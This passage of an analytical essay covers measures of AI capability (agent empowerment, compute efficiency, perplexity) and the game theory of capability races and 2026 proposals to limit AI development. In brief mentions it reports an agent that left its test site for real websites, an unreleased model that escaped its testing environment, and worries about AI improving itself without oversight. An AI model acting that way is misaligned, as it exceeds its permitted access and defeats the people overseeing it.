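All these tests require somebody to set tasks and decide what counts as success. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) tries to avoid this by measuring how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. The usual measure of empowerment covers everything an agent could do, but Song and colleagues estimate how much information the agent's actual actions carry about later states. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls these two quantities potential and effective empowerment.

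For each action, one compares the probability of a later state given the current state and the action with its probability given the current state alone. Effective empowerment is the average of the logarithm of the ratio,

log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)].

Suppose a lift has two buttons, and each always takes the passenger to its own floor. Her potential empowerment is 1 bit. If she presses the two buttons equally often, knowing which one she pressed raises an observer's chance of predicting the floor from 1/2 to 1, so her effective empowerment is also log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If she always presses the same button, her effective empowerment is 0, because the observer could predict the floor without watching her.

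Language-model agents work in text, where one situation can be described in countless ways, so Song and colleagues could not measure influence by counting states. Their method, EELMA, uses transcripts of agents at work. It takes an observation, the agent's next action and an observation from a randomly chosen later moment, and converts each text into a list of numbers. It then trains neural networks to pick out the true later observation from among decoys. One version of the task gives the networks only the current observation, and another adds the action. EELMA measures the action's influence by how much adding it helps the networks identify the later observation.

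Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the method can treat "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as the same state. This is a practical answer to the problem Dreamland raised about splitting outcomes. But which differences count then depends on the language model that produces the numbers, and that model was trained on people's writing.

Song and colleagues first tested their estimates on two games in which they could calculate the true values. In one, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes in the way. In the other, it solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates stayed accurate when the researchers reworded the observations at random, while simple counting did much worse.

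Empowerment also rose and fell with performance. When Song and colleagues stopped agents from reasoning step by step before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too. On three of four simulated websites, empowerment had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward. When they pooled all four sites, the correlation was only 0.39, still higher than the 0.16 or less for measures of how varied an agent's behaviour is.

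Empowerment did not always track performance. On the fourth website, a shop, it had no clear relation to reward, perhaps because the tasks required reasoning about prices more than navigating the site. On an imitation of the forum Reddit, a model called Qwen had high empowerment but performed badly. In 40 percent of its attempts, it had left the test site for real websites. In a customer-service test where nearly every attempt failed, the smallest model had the highest empowerment because it invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. In the last two cases, the agent influenced what happened, but in ways nobody wanted.

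An expert that takes the one best action in every situation would have an effective empowerment of zero, like the passenger who always presses the same button. Song and colleagues gave their agents varied goals, so the agents' behaviour varied. The estimator does not take these goals as input, but they affect the behaviour it measures, so the score partly depends on them.

The theoretical case for empowerment as a measure depends more directly on assumptions about goals. When rewards are spread uniformly across states, empowerment sets a minimum on the average reward an agent can expect. Ji and colleagues prove that, in an environment with finitely many states, potential empowerment sets a minimum on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown reward function, provided that the distribution of reward functions favours no direction. If the distribution favours some directions, an empowered agent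 may not be able to adapt at all.

They also prove that, with continuous states, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while its benefit is arbitrarily small. Suppose someone can set a dial to any of 1,024 distinguishable positions within one millimetre, which gives her 10 bits of empowerment. If moving the dial by a millimetre changes what she cares about by at most a penny, all 10 bits are worth at most a penny. With a million positions she would have about 20 bits, still worth at most a penny.

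Song and colleagues themselves point out that one strong job offer can be better in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. They recommend their measure as a complement to tests of task success. One promising use is to detect when an agent gains access to something. In a version of the shop's administration site that required a login, typing valid credentials had an average score of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can be.)

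### What compute buys

Compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, is easier to measure than capability. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single calculation with decimal numbers. The owner of a data centre can use compute to train a larger model, let a model work longer on each problem, run more copies of it or test more training methods, and can rent out the rest. That makes compute about as flexible as energy, but it is an input, and its results depend on the technique people use.

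According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where it cost ten times as much per task. GPT-6.1 Sol came within three points of the higher score at about an eighth of the cost. Extra effort can also make results worse. On a test of reading complex documents, Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4 percent at high effort and 28.0 percent at the next setting up. A user can avoid this loss by choosing the lower setting, but only if they know which setting suits the task.

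Training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, far less than outsiders had assumed.

Researchers describe better training methods by their algorithmic efficiency. If the old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some target and the new one needs 40, the gain is 2.5 times. This figure is exact for a fixed target but can change with the target. Suppose that reducing a model's error rate to e takes 1/e² units of compute with the old method and 4/e with the new one. The gain is 2.5 times at an error rate of 10%, but at 50% the new method needs twice as much compute as the old one.

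| Target error rate | Old method | New method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 0.5 times |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 10,000 | 400 | 25 times |

A developer with 4 units available should keep the old method, while one who needs an error rate of 1 percent should switch. The new method is 25 times as efficient only in the last row.

Actual announcements are similar. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its method is more than 10 times as efficient as those behind the leading open models, and that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about 50 times less compute.

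The target matters even more when the training data change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with collections of text from the same years. They compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because models trained on different text could not be judged by how well they predicted one fixed set of text. With a compute budget of 10^19 FLOPs, they found that better data had raised efficiency by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Someone who wanted a model to imitate the rambling style of old web forums might well find that carefully filtered modern data made it worse at the task.

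If two methods produced exactly the same model, the one that needed less compute would be better for practically everyone. But methods that reach the same score usually produce different models, which may differ in ways the score doesn't measure.

### Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

A single target that captured general capability would solve this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes one in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His measure is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to guess what comes next in a very large body of text. He argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence this simple process produces. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, since a good predictor can give short codes to whatever is likely to come next.

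Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's log-perplexity, also known as its loss, on a test text. For each token (a word or part of a word), one looks up the probability the model gave it based on the preceding text, such as the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like". One then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. A lower average is better. If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its log-perplexity would be about 1.39. Its perplexity would be e^1.39, or about 4, meaning it was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

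Pachocki published log-perplexity figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. A Chinese summary of his post, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which made fluent conversation possible, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason in steps. Below 0.8, models became transformative in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at about 0.76 they began to solve long-standing open problems one after another. This steady fall, alongside improvement in so many different abilities, is good evidence for something like a general factor. Raschka, too, is fascinated by how well log-perplexity still tracks how good models seem in real use, though it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

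The figures also show an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a forum user objected that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so the jump may come from two years of ordinary research taking effect at once, together with compute that was already available for it.

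Even if the acceleration is real, it is hard to say how much more capable a given drop makes a model. Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect predictor, so log-perplexity has a floor, and 杨 reports Pachocki's caveat that nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.6, a drop from 0.91 to 0.89 would remove about 6 percent of the avoidable loss, and a drop from 0.76 to 0.74 would remove 12.5 percent. If it were 0.3, the same drops would remove about 3 and 4 percent. The numbers also do not show in advance which abilities will come with a drop. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values.

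### What the loss leaves out

Perplexity is an average over tokens in a chosen text, so both the text and the averaging affect the ranking. OpenAI's figures measure how well models predict a fixed sample of its own code. A model that improved only at predicting medical notes or Polish poetry would score little or no better on this measure.

Averaging also gives every token equal weight, regardless of its importance. Suppose each 1,000-token proof has one crucial step, and a model raises the probability of that step from 0.01 to 0.5. This lowers the log-perplexity by only 0.004. Making every token 1 percent more probable lowers it by 0.010, though a mathematician would much prefer the first improvement.

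Comparisons between companies are harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats "chocolate" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its average loss per token on that word is 1.39. If another model divides the word into "choco", with a probability of 1/4, and "late", with a probability of 1 after "choco", its average loss per token is 0.69, although both models gave the whole word the same probability. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular difference. Don't Worry About the Vase raises a concern that OpenAI's own figures may not correct for a change in how its models tokenise text.

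Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Developers next apply reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. Faisal gives the figures he uses to illustrate the problem. They combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

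| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their scores on Epoch AI's scale differ by up to 22 points, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at prediction but scores 12 points below o3. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

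Don't Worry About the Vase draws a similar lesson from OpenAI's graph, which shows hardly any improvement in pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though users would have noticed a great deal of progress in that time.

Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond. Lorica explains that developers who had to keep loss above some level would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways of training. Faisal adds that they might apply heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. A measure that tracks capability well may track it badly once people try to control the measure.

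Kaplan would rather include a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. That corrects for the omission of reinforcement learning, but it requires choosing benchmarks, which perplexity had seemed to avoid. The right measure depends on how the model will be used. A developer choosing a base for further training has reason to look at loss, while a customer who wants to use the model as it is should look at results on tasks like her own.

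Reinforcement learning may also make capability less general. It works best where a program can check each answer, as with a mathematical proof or software that must pass a test, because a developer can then let a model make millions of attempts without paying anyone to judge them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a single capability score will become less informative as training improves, because models will gain more on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones.

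Benchmarks have the same bias as the training, since tests are cheapest to run when a program can mark them. A score built from such tests favours people whose ends are easy to specify in advance, such as an engineer whose program must return the right number, over people like a curator, whose colleagues may disagree about whether an exhibition is any good. Test designers have started to include some of that judgement. FrontierCode 2.0, which Artificial Analysis added to its index in October, measures whether the person in charge of a software project would accept a model's change. The best model met that standard 46 percent of the time, compared with a top score of 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the two tests differ in too many ways for the gap to show how much worse models do on work that takes judgement to assess.

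## What capability races show about superiority

Companies and governments that disagree about what AI is for still compete to build the most capable systems, just as kingdoms and empires have fought for opposite causes with much the same weapons. Some of this agreement about means comes from the rivalry itself. Hobbes traced the pursuit of power to people's fear of losing what they already have. This weakens the case for treating the agreement as better evidence of technical superiority than any benchmark, even though rivals have every reason to find out which techniques work.

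### Why rivals come to want the same things

Suppose one state wants to spread a religion and its neighbour wants to suppress it. Each can build a new weapon or refrain. The table shows how much each state values each outcome by its own ends, with the religious state's value first.

| | Neighbour refrains | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| Religious state refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Religious state builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

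If the neighbour refrains, the religious state gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If the neighbour builds, the religious state gets 2 by building and 1 by refraining. It should therefore build in either case, and the neighbour can reason the same way. Both build and get 2, although both could have had 3 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

With the other state's choice held fixed, the weapon is useful for opposite ends, as an observer might conclude from seeing both states build it. But each state would get 3 if nobody could build the weapon, so both would prefer a world without it.

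When only relative strength matters, two sides can both lose by building up their strength. Suppose each side's chance of winning a war is its share of their combined strength. If each has a strength of 10, each has a 50 percent chance. If one side doubles its strength to 20, its chance rises to 67 percent. If the other side then does the same, both are back at 50 percent, and each has used 10 units of resources that could have gone to temples or schools.

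Suppose, for example, that winning is worth 80 to each side and each unit of strength costs 1. If both sides have 10 units, each can expect a net gain of 40 − 10 = 30. If one side goes to 20 alone, it can expect about 33 and its rival about 17. The rival does better by also going to 20, because each side can then expect 20. They stop there because neither can gain by changing its strength alone.

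If an invention doubles the strength that a unit of spending buys and both sides adopt it, their chances stay at 50 percent, and it is still worth spending 20 each. By contrast, a plough that doubled both sides' harvests would give both more food. Money and energy can help a side win the contest and can also produce goods such as food, so how hard rivals compete for them doesn't show how much they are worth outside the contest.

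The Māori tribes of New Zealand went through something like a capability race in the early nineteenth century. In 1821 the chief Hongi Hika returned from a voyage to England and Sydney with several hundred muskets, and his people overwhelmed tribes that had few or none. Those tribes then bought muskets, largely with flax fibre they cut and scraped by hand. By the 1830s, after many thousands of deaths, most tribes had guns and the early advantage had gone. A chief who refused muskets in 1825 would have been reckless, but the tribes as a whole gained little security from them.

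### Which techniques survive

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed "military–economic adaptationism", the theory that economic and military competition confines the development of technology and society to fairly predictable paths. He offered it as an explanation for technological determinism, the view that technology develops partly by its own logic and does much to shape society. Dafoe thought this view had real value, though most scholars use the term to dismiss a claim.

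A society may adopt a technique out of piety, greed or curiosity. If the technique weakens it, rivals conquer it or take its trade, and if the technique strengthens it, others copy it. The survivors come to resemble one another, although nobody intended this. Dafoe treats this competition as one case of a broader process of selection. In his account, other cases are described by the theories of his opponents, the constructivists, who emphasise how people's interests and interpretations shape technology.

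Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right under different conditions, above all at different scales. Suppose one society in ten has a technique that gives it a 60 percent chance of beating a society without it. In each generation the societies fight in random pairs, and each loser copies the winner, adopting the technique if the winner has it and giving it up if not. Users still lose 40 percent of their wars against non-users, so a historian studying a single war might well explain the result by leadership or luck. But the share of societies with the technique rises from 10 percent to 43 percent after ten generations and 85 percent after twenty.

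The example also depends on the wars. If the societies never met, the technique would stay at 10 percent unless people adopted it for some other reason. Dafoe's theory therefore applies best to large regions and long periods with intense competition, and much less well to something like the design of one town's tramways.

In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler tells a similar story as a tragedy. He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. If all of them choose peace, all can have it. But if one tribe wants conquest, it may destroy a neighbour, or conquer and transform it. A neighbour may also flee and leave its land to the aggressor, or save itself by becoming just as formidable. In every case the ways of power spread. Schmookler concludes that "no one is free to choose peace", although anyone can force the others to seek power.

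In a passage published by OpEdNews, Schmookler contrasts this with the common-sense view that societies develop through people's free choices among the available innovations. He accepts that people at each time and place were doing what they seemed to be doing, but says the selection for power shows only in the long run. He agrees with Dafoe about scale, but puts more weight on the gap between what survives and what people want. A practice can spread across a continent even if nobody, including the victors, thinks it is a good way to live.

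Early states may be an example. criticalmaas points out in *No True Scotland* that agrarian states tended to outcompete their pastoralist neighbours, but many left most of their subjects with less freedom and a lower quality of life, which shows even in people's height and lifespan. A farmer who was shorter and died younger than a herder had little reason to call the state's techniques superior, unless the alternative was having no state of his own and living next to a stronger one.

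Criticalmaas also doubts that competition selects as reliably as this suggests. States sometimes fell to rivals that lacked their technology, as when the Sea Peoples attacked the kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean at the end of the Bronze Age. Complex supply chains made some states more vulnerable to ecological shocks, and some peoples without central bureaucracies outlasted neighboring empires. Judging techniques by who won introduces survivorship bias, because the losers' techniques leave fewer traces. Anything made of perishable materials also leaves fewer traces. For example, the Kushan built wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.

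It is also circular to call a technique superior because its users won and then explain their victory by its superiority. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. To test Dafoe's theory, one has to identify the degree of competition separately from the result.

### Japan with and without foreign threats

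Japan is a reasonable test because the threat to it changed much more suddenly than its culture or geography. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, during a long series of civil wars. Japanese smiths were soon making guns in large numbers, and Oda Nobunaga's gunners helped him win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Lords with different ambitions and from different Buddhist sects all bought guns, as the theory predicts.

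The Tokugawa family established its rule in 1603 and destroyed its last major rival in 1615. Its government then confined most gunmaking to a few licensed workshops and ordered fewer guns. It had good reason, since a peasant with a gun could kill a trained swordsman. Lords still kept guns in their arsenals and farmers used them against wild animals, so the claim in some popular accounts that Japan gave up the gun altogether is an exaggeration. But Japanese guns changed little over the next two centuries, while European armies replaced the matchlock with the flintlock and then with percussion rifles.

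No foreign power seriously attacked Japan in that time. In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry demanded that the country open its ports. British ships bombarded Kagoshima in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries attacked Shimonoseki in 1864. The two domains attacked, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought Western rifles and ships and led the overthrow of the Tokugawa government in 1868. The new rulers introduced conscription, abolished the privileges of the samurai and built a modern industry. Their forces defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

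This fits the theory's conditions well. Japan held back while it was sheltered and adopted its rivals' weapons and many of their institutions soon after it lost that shelter. This policy change also required a change of ends, or at least of priorities, since the samurai who had wanted to expel the foreigners later dismantled their own class.

But Japan's restraint on guns lasted for more than two centuries. A Japanese official in 1700 who ranked guns below domestic peace was not making a mistake about technique. Competition later ruled out keeping matchlocks, but it still left the country's leaders with choices. They modelled the army first on France's and then on Prussia's, and the navy on Britain's, and they put an emperor at the centre of the new state. Japan is also a single case, which historians picked because its story is striking, so it cannot show how often the pattern holds.

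### Electricity and submarines

It is easy to compare a rifle with a matchlock, but harder to say who leads in a technology with hundreds of uses, the kind that most resembles an all-purpose means. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) studied how such general-purpose technologies affect military strength. They define these technologies by three features: great scope for continual improvement, uses in many different sectors, and benefits that depend on changes in related technologies. Electricity is the standard example.

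Electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electric systems for aiming ships' guns. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s had instead predicted guns that fired electric shocks and rays that would destroy armies. Electricity also made factories more productive, so they could turn out more shells and vehicles. These changes came slowly. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

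Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. In the years before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the American army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army could hardly keep skilled electricians, let alone train enough of them, so it depended on companies' expertise.

Russia led in some military uses of electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 its forces pioneered the jamming of enemy radio. But it had no leading electrical companies and imported essential components. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. At the battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read Russian marching orders and captured 100,000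 men.

Russia's general poverty might explain this just as well. To allow for that, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which appeared in the same period but had few uses outside war. Russia kept closer to Britain in submarines. It launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912, and in 1916–17 its Bars class submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic, compared with fifteen that British submarines sank there in total. A small group of skilled engineers was enough to develop submarines but not to electrify an army. The comparison supports the theory well, though Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that it is one case.

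The country with the most impressive single application may not be ahead. If one army improves one of ten equally important functions by 50 percent and another improves all ten by 10 percent, the second gains twice as much in total, even though the first has the better demonstration. Similarly, the company or country with the highest-scoring AI model does not necessarily get the most from AI. Ding and Dafoe expect a wide base of AI engineers to matter more than star researchers. They also expect countries whose armed forces are well connected to a strong civilian industry to have the advantage, which could reinforce the lead of already powerful countries.

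They suggested that AI's military effects might take until around the 2050s to mature if it followed electricity's timetable. That estimate predates the rapid progress of 2026. They distinguish progress in a technology from its adoption, so better models alone would not refute their estimate. But Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. Dynamos could not design better dynamos or help officers install them. If AI can do much of the complementary work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies, the lag may be far shorter.

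A general-purpose technology is the best candidate for a means that helps with almost any end, and its military value depends on that breadth. But the breadth also makes it hard to measure a country's lead with a single number, because the size of the lead depends on which uses one counts and how many years one waits before measuring. The standard indices of national power have the same problem.

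### A race that rewards cutting corners

The delay matters less if the first developer gains a decisive advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that situation as a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then avoids a disaster with probability s.

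A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With n teams, each team's best choice of safety level, if the others reason the same way, is s = μ/(ne), or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Each team balances the danger of its own AI against the danger of losing. More rivals make losing more likely, and more enmity makes it worse.

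If everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, determines the result. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety level to just under s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that safety level, up to full safety, without tempting the runner-up to overtake. The table gives the average chance of avoiding a disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

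| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows the capabilities | Everybody knows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | 58% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 17% |

*Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams, more enmity and more information all raise the danger, and it presents the last result as surprising. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, and a leader that knows this has to cut them too. The danger is greatest when skill matters little. For example, if capabilities range only from 0 to 0.2, two teams with an enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities choose a safety level of 0.1, which makes a disaster 90 percent likely.

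In all these cases the most capable team wins, as it would if every team took full precautions. The race correctly identifies the best developers, but sacrificing safety does not improve any team's overall chance of winning. The same was true of the money the two armies spent in doubling from 10 to 20.

The model leaves out that real teams can see part of what their rivals do, change course as they go, and make agreements, and that a safety failure may slow a developer down before it causes a disaster. According to *ai race*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model applies to any technology whose first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Whether AI is such a technology is disputed. If Ding and Dafoe are right that the benefits come slowly and depend on a whole economy, a few months' lead with an AI model may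 be worth much less than racing teams believe.

### Proposals for limits in late 2026

Some leading developers now want to slow their own race. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it. In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps how serious the stakes are.

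In the earlier game, a developer that pauses while its rival keeps building earns 1. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on November 30. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wrote that a pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that common rules are necessary so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Under their proposal, developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman favour measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki had proposed, and want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

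OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes competition between companies as a source of progress and choice and a protection against concentrated power. It also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. But as Constantin points out, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

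Those omissions affect whether rivals will restrain themselves. Suppose the two states play their game every year, and each refrains until the other builds, then builds every year after that. A state that keeps refraining gets 3 a year, while one that builds first gets 4 that year and 2 in each later year. Refraining is better for a state that values next year's results more than half as much as this year's. But this works only if each state can see what the other has done and there is a next year in which to retaliate. A company that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead has little reason to fear retaliation.

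Anthropic answered on December 4. Kaplan objected to a limit based on prediction alone, but he published Anthropic's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He said his main concern was that AI might keep improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic had already proposed to report how much of its research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how it divides its compute. It also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would provide some of the checking that OpenAI's proposal lacks.

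The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that openness could also make the race worse. Companies can learn from capability figures how close their rivals are, and in the model that knowledge reduces safety. With oversight figures, they can check whether the others are keeping their side of a bargain, which they need to know if restraint is to be repeated. The model does not allow for bargains, so it does not show that publishing capability scores is a mistake, but it does suggest that companies should not publish them without evidence about precautions.

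An agreement among companies would not end the rivalry between governments either. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two governments with such different ends can evidently agree that some uses of a powerful means are bad for both. But their statement set no limit on how capable AI may become and gave neither side a way to check on the other.

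These proposals are evidence of how the developers in the race see it. If more capability were better for every end, they would have no reason to ask for limits on it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company near the front might also welcome rules that keep others from overtaking it. Still, a company that pauses even though pausing puts it at a disadvantage gives some sign that it is sincere.

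### Better for every end, or better at winning?

Defenders of technical superiority can interpret all this in their favour. Almost every end requires someone to survive to pursue it, and survival was one of Tarsney's main examples of a larger option set. If competition destroys societies that lack a technique, the technique is better for priests, merchants and egalitarians, whether or not they admire it.

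But a state can survive without winning. In the game between the two states, both survive if both refrain from arming, and both are better off than if both arm. Weapons become necessary for survival only because a rival has them or may get them. The argument therefore shows only that, given the contest, a technique is better for nearly everyone.

A society may also survive only by giving up what its members wanted to preserve. Suppose a threatened society has a 40 percent chance of surviving if it keeps its way of life and a 90 percent chance if it imitates its rival. If imitation preserves half of what its members value, they should imitate, since 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 is more than 0.4. If it preserves only a third, they should not, because that gives 0.3. The break-even point is about 44 percent. How much imitation would preserve in a real society depends on what its members value, so even a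 technique that more than doubles the chance of survival is not better for every end.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, faced this choice in 1835. They had lived in isolation for centuries under a law against killing, attributed to their ancestor Nunuku. That year about 900 Māori arrived from the mainland with guns. Some younger men wanted to fight, and the Moriori outnumbered the newcomers, but the elders decided that the law was a moral obligation and not just a way to keep the peace among themselves. The invaders killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only about 100 Moriori were left.

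Few people would have chosen as the elders did, and one can argue that they misjudged what the invaders would do. But the outcome doesn't show that they chose the wrong means to their end, because their end included not killing. The same goes for anyone who refuses power on principle, as Ellul recommended. The outcome does show, as Schmookler argued, that a people cannot stay out of a contest merely by declining to take part.

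The alternative reading is that the contest itself supplies an end. Rivals who disagree about everything else agree that artillery ranks above swords because each of them needs to avoid losing. On this reading, competition gives people with different final ends the same intermediate one, rather than revealing a ranking of techniques that holds whatever people's ends are. The ranking lasts only while the contest continues in the same form. Guns were more useful to a Japanese lord in 1575 than in 1700. After 1945 Japan lived under American protection, spent little on its armed forces and became one of the world's largest economies. Ranking its techniques by their value in war would have left out most of what its people were good at.

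This reading seems more accurate, because it explains both why rivals' preferences converge and why the convergence can disappear. But it doesn't make the ranking optional, because no single participant can end a contest, and some contests outlast everyone who takes part in them. A contest's effects also continue after it is over. If one company or government gained a permanent lead in AI, there would be no more reason to rank techniques by how well they serve the race, but everyone else would have to live with the winner's ends.
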